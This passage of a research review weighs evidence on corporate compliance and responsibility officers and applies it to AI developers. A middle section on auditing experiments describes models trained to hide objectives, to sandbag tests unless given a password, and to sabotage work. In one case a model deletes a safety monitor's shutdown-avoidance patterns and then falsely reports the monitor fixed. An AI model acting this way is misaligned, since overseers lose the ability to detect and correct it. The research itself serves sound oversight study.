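Under a later rule that stems from the same Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, now requires listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that depended on misstated results. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder's business school analysed data from 2019 to 2024, and included both firms that adopted a recovery policy when the rule took effect in 2022 and firms that already had one by choice. The university's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) reports that companies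 responded by improving their accounting, and did not raise chief executives' pay to compensate for the risk or move away from performance-based pay.

That bears on Spamann's worry that people would demand a lot of money to accept personal liability. They seem not to, at least when they can lose only a bonus they should not have received. The study is still a working paper, and a few years of data from around a pandemic are limited evidence. But its results are more encouraging than those on compulsory risk officers and committees, perhaps because the bonus rule gives executives something to lose.

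### Whether expertise helps

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires auditors to give an opinion on whether large listed companies have effective internal controls over their accounts. The first opinions covered 2004. *Financial executive qualifications, financial executive turnover, and adverse SOX 404 opinions* (Li, Sun and Ettredge, 2010) found that companies whose controls were judged ineffective had less qualified finance chiefs. These companies were also more likely to change their finance chief in 2005 and to choose someone with better qualifications. Those that hired a better-qualified finance chief were more likely to correct the weaknesses in their controls.

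The order of events makes it more plausible that qualifications matter, but does not prove it. A small company in financial difficulty may have poor controls and also be unable to attract a good finance chief. After a failed audit, the board is likely to buy new software and hire more accountants at about the same time as it hires the new chief, and any of these changes could have fixed the problem.

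Expertise appears to have had the opposite effect on the boards of American banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that banks took more risk before the crisis if more of their independent directors were financial experts. These banks performed slightly better in good times and much worse in the crisis. A 2010 version of the paper found that the link between expertise and poor performance in the crisis was stronger at larger banks. The data run from 2003 to 2008, so they cover one boom and the start of one bust.

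A bank might have recruited directors who understood complicated securities because it already planned to trade in them. Minton and colleagues reject a more cynical version of this explanation, in which powerful chief executives picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted. They think the directors supported the extra risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time.

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern at 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Froneberg and his colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs on those boards were overconfident. Members of cooperative banks have less to gain from risk-taking than ordinary shareholders do, which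 makes it harder to attribute the American result to greed.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the jobs are different. An auditor can say fairly clearly whether a company reconciles its bank statements, and someone who knows the standard is more likely to meet it. How much risk a bank should take depends on judgement and on whose money is at stake. A director who understands mortgage securities may see dangers in them that a retired general would miss, but is also more likely to feel comfortable with them. Expertise helps people get what they want, which is not always safety. Whitehouse (2018), in Compliance Week, reported a study that similarly found that accounting expertise combined with high executive pay can increase the risk of misstatements.

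Officers at AI companies have to both spot flaws in tests and decide whether to launch models. An officer who understands model evaluations is surely more likely to notice that a test omitted a basic technique, as some of Anthropic's early tests did. It is much less clear whether the same person would be more cautious about launching the model. A co-founder with a scientific background and a large shareholding resembles the directors in Minton's study at least as much as the finance chiefs in Li's.

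### Pressure from the chief executive

A finance chief usually understands the accounts better than any other senior executive, so ignorance is rarely a good explanation when they are false. In *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2011) tested whether finance chiefs falsify accounts to raise the value of their own shares and options, or because the chief executive has pressured them to.

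Feng and colleagues matched companies that had manipulated their accounts with similar companies that had not. Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies had no more to gain from a higher share price than their counterparts, which suggests that they were not after the money, and they faced substantial legal costs when caught. The chief executives of these companies did have more to gain than their counterparts, and more power. The researchers conclude that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure.

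This is an inference by elimination, and a finance chief can have motives other than shares, such as keeping the job. The sample also contains only manipulations that came to light, and companies with domineering chief executives may make more enemies and so get caught more often. Still, the finding counts against the view that a well-informed officer is enough. These officers signed manipulated accounts even though they had custody of them, understood them and were legally accountable for them.

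Kutter, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Potsdam, found that individual finance chiefs had a larger effect on financial misreporting than chief executives did, particularly when the misreporting was fraudulent. If so, a chief executive who wants false accounts has good reason to care who the finance chief is, and may replace one who refuses to produce them.

*Executive Lawyers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) reports that lawyers served as executives in 44% of American corporations by 2016. Companies that hired a lawyer into an executive post later had 50% fewer compliance breaches and 32% fewer monitoring breaches, relative to the trend at other companies. These effects are very large, but some of the improvement may come from a company's decision to clean up, of which hiring the lawyer was only one part. *Executive Lawyers* also warns that executive lawyers face growing pressure to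 spend their time on strategy, such as new business, at the expense of their work as gatekeepers.

Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when the company appointed him Responsible Scaling Officer. Even without threats, an officer with two jobs at a fast-growing company will presumably give more time to the one with deadlines.

### Who finds wrongdoing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces who exposed each of the 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The table shows its figures for some of the main groups, alongside those from a draft two years earlier.

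| Who revealed the fraud | Dyck and colleagues, 2007 | Dyck and colleagues, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| SEC | 6% | 7% |

In the later version of their study of fraud, Dyck and colleagues found that auditors and the SEC, whose job includes finding false accounts, together revealed less than a fifth of the frauds. Journalists revealed more than auditors did. In the 2007 draft, they calculated that people and bodies with an explicit duty to look found 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards. The Act may have made them more diligent, although scandals like Enron would probably have frightened auditors into looking harder anyway.

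"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" explains the pattern by access to information and by incentives. Employees come across fraud in the course of their work, but reporting it often damages their careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Financial rewards appear to encourage reporting. Under US law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and this applies to much of health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% elsewhere, and the paper's 2007 draft found no sign that such rewards encouraged frivolous suits.

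The study shows who finds the failures that get past officers, but it is poor evidence of how often officers catch problems early, because a fraud that a finance chief quietly stopped in its first month would never have become a reported case.

Whistleblowing within companies leaves better records. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports from a firm that runs reporting systems for more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. They see heavy use of the system as a sign that employees are willing to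 bring problems to management.

The problem of careful firms is especially serious here. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes the researchers' finding that companies use these systems less if they are growing fast, have weak governance or controls, or show signs of manipulating their earnings. A busy hotline may therefore be mainly a sign of a well-run company, which would make it less useful as a remedy but still as useful as a signal. A board that receives few reports from a company with these traits should not be much reassured.

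AI developers are growing about as fast as companies ever do. If the quarterly updates to Anthropic's board listed no possible breaches, that could mean the company follows its rules or that nobody uses the reporting channel. A director would need some other way to tell which, such as asking a sample of engineers whether they had seen anything they considered reporting.

### Whether naming someone responsible helps

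Some of the best evidence on giving a person or committee responsibility for a goal comes from efforts to make American management more diverse. *Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used federal data on the staff of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers had tried three broad approaches: making someone responsible for progress, training managers to be less biased, and reducing the isolation of women and minority workers through mentoring and networks.

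Making someone responsible for diversity had the largest effect. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, for example, the odds that its managers were white women rose by 19%, black women by 27% and black men by 12%. Mentoring and networks had a smaller effect, and training had little. Training worked better at workplaces that had made someone responsible, perhaps because somebody then checked whether managers did what the trainers had told them.

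Because the researchers followed the same workplaces for years, lasting differences between employers cannot explain the results. A recent commitment to diversity could still have led an employer both to set up a committee and to promote more women. But such an employer would probably have paid for training too, and the training did not produce similar gains. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) later supported the finding on training, reporting that even antibias courses designed by psychologists have small effects or none, and that reducing measured bias does not necessarily reduce discrimination.

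A diversity committee can measure its progress more easily than a responsibility officer can. Anyone can count how many managers are women, and the employer must report the figures to the government every year. A committee that sees no progress in one department knows which manager to call. An officer responsible for preventing catastrophe has no such number, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the officer did well. The finding probably applies best to countable duties, such as running required tests on time or keeping a monitor switched on. Someone whose job included checking a weekly coverage figure might have discovered much sooner that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for its contractors.

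Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime made particular senior executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. For *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh ran a survey and interviewed 41 accountable executives and people who reported to them, at 15 organisations. The executives felt more accountable under the regime and described themselves as more careful and deliberate. However, people are not the best judges of their own diligence, and the study does not show that the banks had fewer failures.

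When American prosecutors settle a case of corporate misconduct, they sometimes require the company to accept an independent monitor for a few years. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy found in *Out of Site Out of Mind* that companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there, but that violations returned to their earlier levels after the monitor left. Innovation also fell, and it did not recover.

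All these companies had already been in trouble and prosecutors were still paying attention, so some improvement might have come without a monitor. The relapse is harder to explain that way, unless prosecutors stopped paying attention at the same time. For AI companies, the result suggests that outsiders who stay, such as the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised, would work better than an inspection that ends. The loss of innovation is a real drawback, and developers would certainly raise it.

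Recent work on compliance officers mostly covers what they believe. In November 2025, the University of Amsterdam research group C-Lab (2025) announced a paper based on interviews with compliance officers about how to change behaviour in organisations. According to the paper, little is known about what officers have learned from experience, or how well this matches the scientific evidence. The consultancy KPMG (2026) surveyed 725 ethics and compliance chiefs and found that 67% were confident about assessing where their work overlapped with that of departments such as legal and internal audit. Neither study compares the officers' views with what later went wrong at their companies.

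### From banks to AI developers

The findings about pressure and standing probably apply best to AI companies, since they depend mostly on how people behave towards a boss and very little on what the company makes. If finance chiefs will sign accounts they understand to be false for a powerful chief executive, a scientist would not obviously find it easier to refuse. Many AI companies also have founders with unusual control. Safety staff may be braver than finance chiefs, but nobody has measured this.

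Findings that depend on public records carry over less well to AI. A bank that lends recklessly will eventually have to report bad loans in its accounts. If a model has learned to behave well only when someone is testing it, the developer's accounts may never show the fault, and revenue may rise for years while it remains. A study that used share prices to judge AI safety officers, as Aebi and colleagues did with risk officers, would mostly measure how well the products sold.

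Outsiders would also discover fewer of the failures at an AI company. Journalists and industry regulators revealed about a quarter of the frauds in Dyck's later figures, partly because thousands of people can read a balance sheet. Few people can interpret the logs of a model's test run, and most of them work for the company that holds the logs. Employees may therefore have to reveal a larger share of AI failures, which would make protecting and rewarding them more important than in an ordinary company. Outsiders can still detect failures that reach their own computers. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did, without access to OpenAI's records.

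Local representatives have a rough counterpart in the investment business, where some firms outsource the role of compliance chief. Nearly 8% of compliance chiefs at SEC-registered investment advisers were paid by a third party in 2024, according to Financial Planning's *More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?* The SEC warned about this trend in 2015 and reminded firms that they remain responsible whoever holds the title. Comparing these advisers' violations with those of firms that employ their own compliance chief would be one of the few ways to learn whether outside firms do the job worse. Advisers that outsource are probably smaller and simpler, so the comparison would have to account for that.

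A direct study of AI developers would have too few companies. Suppose a company with a weak officer has a serious failure in 10% of years and a company with a strong one in 5%. A researcher would need about 860 company-years of data, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by early 2026 would take about 72 years to produce that much.

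Data on smaller events would accumulate faster. Companies could publish how many alerts their staff passed to an executive, how often an officer sent back a risk assessment and how many launches were delayed as a result. A developer that reported these figures honestly might at first look worse than one that published nothing, just as a company looks worse when its hotline receives many reports.

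## Experiments on what overseers and auditors catch

A study of real failures at AI developers would need decades of data, but researchers can create failures on purpose and see who finds them. They have done this with AI models that have hidden faults, and have run related experiments with pollution auditors, recruiters and company hotlines. The main weakness of the bank studies is that careful organisations tend to choose better arrangements, and some of the experiments avoid this by assigning working conditions at random. None of them tested a responsibility officer at an AI company, so the results apply to one only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

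### Searching a model for a hidden fault

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and another team tries to work out what is wrong with it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

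Four teams are too few to show what determined success, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Access to tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data was key to winning, but a single agent with that access still usually failed. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so these figures may be too high.

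Sheshadri and her or his colleagues wanted to know which kinds of access help across many different faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered users, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheated on coding tests. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

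| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes many different openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
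| A helper that makes the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not require access to the model's internal workings. Tools that used such access raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it for models trained more strongly not to confess. For the hardest quarter of the models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

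Access alone no longer determines the result, because the investigator often failed to use the access it had. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did so. In a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool detected internal activity related to competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In terms of the four steps, it had received the sign but not understood it.

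The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably use the same tools better. The faults may also have been unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

The result for summaries may be the most relevant to a responsibility officer. Investigators that read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those that had only chat. One hidden behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals. Investigators found it in 60 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. The summaries helped with some other faults, and they came from a program whose standard settings concentrate on sabotage. People may react differently, but an officer with a polished Risk Report could also feel less need to ask questions.

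### Models that hide what they can do

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does badly on tests of its dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the question. The other three were harmless, but the team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

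Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read five models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by labeling every model harmless. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

The auditors were then given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, because a single example of a correct answer restored its full performance. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

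Before this second phase, a tool that looks for deception in a model's internal activity had correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But it had also raised false alarms, and the auditors could not easily tell which results to believe. An officer with no technical training would presumably have found that even harder.

In the main game, a single team of auditors faced opponents who had trained the models specifically to fool them. In a practice game, where the opponents made little effort, reading answers and trying prompts mostly worked, although the auditors still missed one sandbagging model. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find than those in the main game.

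Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test before measuring their abilities, which should remove much of the sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it. An officer could insist on this step without knowing how to recognise sandbagging. This supports the view that the person who signs can sometimes rely on requiring the right procedure. The remedy may work less well on a model that sandbags without having been trained to than on one trained to underperform until it is given a password.

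### What a summary can leave out

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that an automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models and summarised the results. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

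The agent's overall summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of conversations into one report. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the conversations with the most worrying scores.

In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the patterns the monitor used to recognise deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. It then reported that the monitor was fixed, and anyone who read only that report would have had no reason to worry.

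Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing what an officer reads with what an engineer can read. Working from the same evidence as the summary, a skilled person who opened some of the original records caught three saboteurs, while the summary revealed one. Anthropic had also cited its pre-release audits as evidence in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, so the report's strength depended partly on somebody reading the transcripts.

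The sample is tiny, and the saboteurs did not try to hide. Detecting them from the summary was also unusually hard, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's products do. All three saboteurs' average scores would have stood out against those of an ordinary product. Summaries may therefore work reasonably well when most models behave well and a bad one is obviously different, but a saboteur that recognised tests and behaved well during them might go unnoticed both in the summary and by the person reading the transcripts.

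### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The auditors in these games wanted to find faults, but a commercial auditor's client may prefer a clean report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit each year, and many choose and pay a private firm to do it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement at those plants for two years.

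The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover sampling. Other plants paid their auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, which at most plants was too little to cover all the measurements. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

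Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but rechecks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the worst polluters stood to lose the most from honest audits. The average reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants outside the reform, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if those readings are capped.

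Lack of skill does not explain the false reports. Each audit team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more violations at the plants in the reform.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests they helped. But the changes probably depend on one another. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency no matter how well the job pays.

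AI developers also choose most of their outside reviewers and decide what they can see, as METR's work at Anthropic illustrates. A regulator could copy the rechecks by rerunning a random fifth of a developer's safety tests. This might be easier than rechecking a factory, because a stored model does not change from week to week. However, factory emissions have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement. Rerunning a model's tests would show whether the developer had reported the results honestly, but not whether the tests could find the danger.

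### Overseers who judge one case at a time

Many overseers at organisations that use AI check individual recommendations, such as whom to hire. A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a simple task, either adding numbers or deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

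About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a system that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair system, while those using the biased one tended to favour men. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

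Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Overseers can therefore reject many recommendations and still pass on a system's bias, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

The experiment gave participants little chance to do better. They saw the same six facts about each applicant as the biased system did, so they had no separate information to check it against. Their pay depended on the applicant's performance, not on fairness, and most would have earned more by following either system every time. Later interviews with 13 participants found that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers with competence, training and authority, but Gaudeul and colleagues'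 results suggest that overseers also need a reason to disagree with the system and separate information on which to base the disagreement.

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, had much better information. Since August 2016, a computer model has given most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done.

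Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the others. They had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect. Their suspicions were often well founded, since the social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others.

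Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case in the highest-risk category, but they still investigated only 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly put there, compared with 66% of the whole category.

The workers had heard the original call and could look up the family's records, and many had done the job before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably helped, but they could not test it because they studied past decisions rather than assigning workers to different conditions. Most of the errors were also small. New workers who have always had a score to rely on might do worse.

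The call workers seem to have corrected many individual scores without realising that the scoring system itself was faulty. Their success is good evidence for keeping people involved in decisions about families, but weaker evidence that an overseer would find the cause of a problem. To find the cause, someone has to collect the overrides and ask why there are so many of a particular kind. A deployer's chief AI officer could do this without understanding how the model works.

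### Reporting wrongdoing to see who answers

The call workers could act on what they saw, but an engineer who notices a problem often has to persuade someone more senior to act. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested whether firms' official channels for reporting concerns work. He contacted the integrity hotlines of nearly 250 firms with concerns about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asked each firm what to do.

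Soltes met at least one obstacle at a fifth of the firms, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that rejected messages or a link to the wrong website. About 10% of the firms did not reply in a reasonable time. Most hotlines therefore worked, and in an earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes concluded that claims that companies routinely ignore hotline reports are exaggerated.

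The earlier version also shows that about 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. Firms with recent regulatory violations or a high predicted risk of weak internal controls were more likely to do so. When the question was about bribery, firms with a high predicted risk of weak controls were also more likely to reply, without asking for more information, that it was fine to go ahead.

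A company can reply promptly to a report and still not investigate it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who found that staff had called its hotline more than seven times over two years about the same scheme, and nobody had followed up properly. The scheme cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

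Asking for advice is also easier than accusing a powerful colleague, so the test probably makes hotlines look somewhat better than they are for the employees who need them most. But the test is cheap, and few people seem to run it. Auditors and regulators do not usually check that a hotline works. In California, state officials or a company's own directors could send a realistic warning through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires and see how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act.

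### Access, skill and independence compared

These experiments measured such different things that nobody can rank access, skill and independence by effect size. Some comparisons are still possible within studies that changed one of the three and left the others much the same.

In Gujarat, equally qualified audit firms gave different results depending on who chose, paid and checked them, so a lack of independence can evidently keep auditors from using the skill they have. The auditors in the AI games had no client to please and still missed many faults, so independence is not enough when a fault is hard to find.

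The *AuditBench* experiments come closest to separating skill from access. When the investigator used a basic form of each of the three most successful techniques and had to think up its own inputs, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. When a helper generated many varied inputs for it, the rate rose to between 52% and 58%. The investigator had the same access to the model in both cases, but the helper used that access better and more often.

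None of the experiments trained some participants and not others, so they do not show how much an officer would gain from a course in model evaluation. Bowman's success came from long experience, which a course might not replace.

The type of failure probably determines which of the three matters most. If a team has skipped a required test or misreported its result, an independent officer who orders random rechecks has a good chance of finding out, even without much technical skill. If the only sign of failure is a strange exchange in one of 2,000 transcripts, somebody skilled has to read that transcript, and an independent officer who sees only the summary will probably miss the failure.

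AI companies could test whether the people who approve models catch more problems when they see evidence from an audit as well as its summary. Anthropic already trains saboteur models to check its audits, and it could use them for this test. Some senior staff would receive only the summary of an audit, and others the same summary with 50 of the most worrying conversations. If the first group caught a third of the saboteurs and the second caught two-thirds, the company would need a little over 30 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

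One officer who receives a report every few months could not make that many decisions, so colleagues would have to stand in. But even an occasional planted fault might make the officer more careful. There was tentative evidence in Gujarat that after a recheck at one client's plant, auditors reported more accurately at other plants that were not subject to rechecks.

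## Surveys and inspections of people in these posts

An experiment on a company's officers needs the company's consent. Regulators and professional bodies have mostly used questionnaires instead, and a few researchers have demanded figures under freedom-of-information law. These methods can show whether thousands of people have the time, information and support their jobs need. They are worse at showing whether officers catch failures, because officers can't report the ones they didn't notice.

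### Data protection officers

The closest large precedent for an AI company's responsibility officer is the data protection officer. The GDPR requires one at public authorities and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises on data protection law, checks that the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator. Employers must involve the officer in every data protection issue, provide adequate resources and let the officer report directly to top management. They may not tell the officer how to do the job or punish the officer for doing it. The EU's Code of Practice gives much weaker rights to the executive who monitors risk at an AI developer.

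In 2023, 25 data protection authorities checked how well employers were meeting these duties. Their combined findings are in the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, is the body through which these authorities work together. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 28%. Only 2,382 came from officers. The rest came from organisations, which gave a rosier picture:

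| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is always consulted on data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Most authorities questioned only one of the two groups, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. The EDPB also noticed that answers about compliance were more favourable in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys. An AI regulator that asks a developer whether its officer is well informed is therefore likely to get an overly favourable answer.

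Another 46% of officers had enough information most of the time, and only about 12% had it less often. These figures are less reassuring if the gaps are not random, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests they may not be, because staff have the most reason to leave an officer out when they expect an objection. Officers also cannot easily tell when something is missing.

Nearly half of the officers had done such work for at least six years, so inexperience does not seem to be the main problem. About 64% knew their industry's law, but only 39% knew about information security. A lawyer in this post can judge whether a company had legal grounds to collect data, but may need help to tell whether its engineers deleted it.

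Many officers are also short of time. In the median country, only 46% worked full time in the post. Where authorities surveyed the private sector, 91% of replies described the officer's resources as sufficient, compared with 66% where they surveyed the public sector. Officers in public bodies were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. Public bodies use some of the AI systems that can do individuals the most harm, such as those that assess benefit claims, and the people who oversee these systems may well face the same shortages.

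The authorities found several kinds of conflict of interest. In the median country, 17% of respondents said the officer took part in decisions about processing personal data. About 33% said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, on which the officer is supposed to give independent advice. About 14% said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids.

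The EU's highest court held in February 2023 that data protection officers may have a conflict of interests if they also decide why and how their organisation processes data. A similar rule for AI developers would probably stop a chief science officer from also serving as responsibility officer.

Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year, and in four countries at least 30% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to it at all. Three authorities found officers who reported to lower-level managers instead. When organisations rejected the officer's advice, only 35% always recorded why. Recording the reasons would take little effort and would give a regulator something to examine after a failure.

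Ten national authorities thought the results broadly satisfactory, while four considered awareness and compliance low. In the announcement that accompanied the report, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the EDPB called the results encouraging because most officers said they had the skills, information and means to do the job, but it added that too many did not. A good average is reassuring when more than 700,000 organisations have registered such officers, but less so for advanced AI, where so few developers are subject to the Code's strictest rules that one badly placed officer could matter a great deal.

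### Pressure on officers

Data protection officers report more friction in surveys by their own associations. *In the DPO's Own Words*, by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, reports on an anonymous online survey of 1,120 officers in April and May 2024. Half had experienced conflict with management and manipulation of information. Only a third said they had never been in a situation that compromised their independence. About 41% had worried about their jobs, feared a reaction from management, received instructions on how to handle a case, or faced threats and pressure.

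Actual punishment seems to be much rarer. In the EDPB's inspection, no more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing the job. Organisations gave most of those answers, so the true figure may be higher. But fear can affect officers even where punishment is rare, because an officer who avoids conflict gives nobody a reason to retaliate. Half of the officers surveyed by Gaullier and her colleagues said they would not tell their regulator if someone compromised their independence. That is a poor sign for rules that rely on an accountable person to warn the authorities, as the AI Act does with local representatives.

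A warning can also fail to reach top management. About 68% of officers could take a dissenting opinion there directly, but 26% had to clear it with their own manager first. If that manager is responsible for the problem, the warning may go no further. Many officers also had little help preparing a case, because 42% worked entirely alone. And 38% felt they lacked the knowledge they needed.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The questionnaire took about 30 minutes, and people with a grievance are more likely to finish one that long. German and French officers made up 78% of the sample. CEDPO, which ran the survey, is a confederation of data protection associations that represents officers and wants to improve their position.

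Newer surveys suggest the strain has not eased. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in technology, surveyed more than 1,800 of its privacy specialists worldwide, and 65% considered their jobs more stressful than five years earlier. The most common cause was the rapid evolution of technology. Only 36% thought their privacy budget was appropriate, while 42% thought it too small, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*. Specialists rarely call their budgets too large, so changes in these answers over time are more informative than the percentages in a single survey.

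Few surveys ask whether the work succeeds. noyb's *DPO survey* (2024) came close. It covered more than 1,000 data protection professionals at European companies, and about 74% thought that a regulator who walked into an average company would find relevant violations. noyb brings privacy complaints against companies and wants stricter enforcement, and the respondents were judging companies in general, which they know less well than their own employers. Still, many people who do this work evidently do not believe that having a data protection officer is enough to keep a company within the law, though nobody knows how many more violations there would be without these officers.

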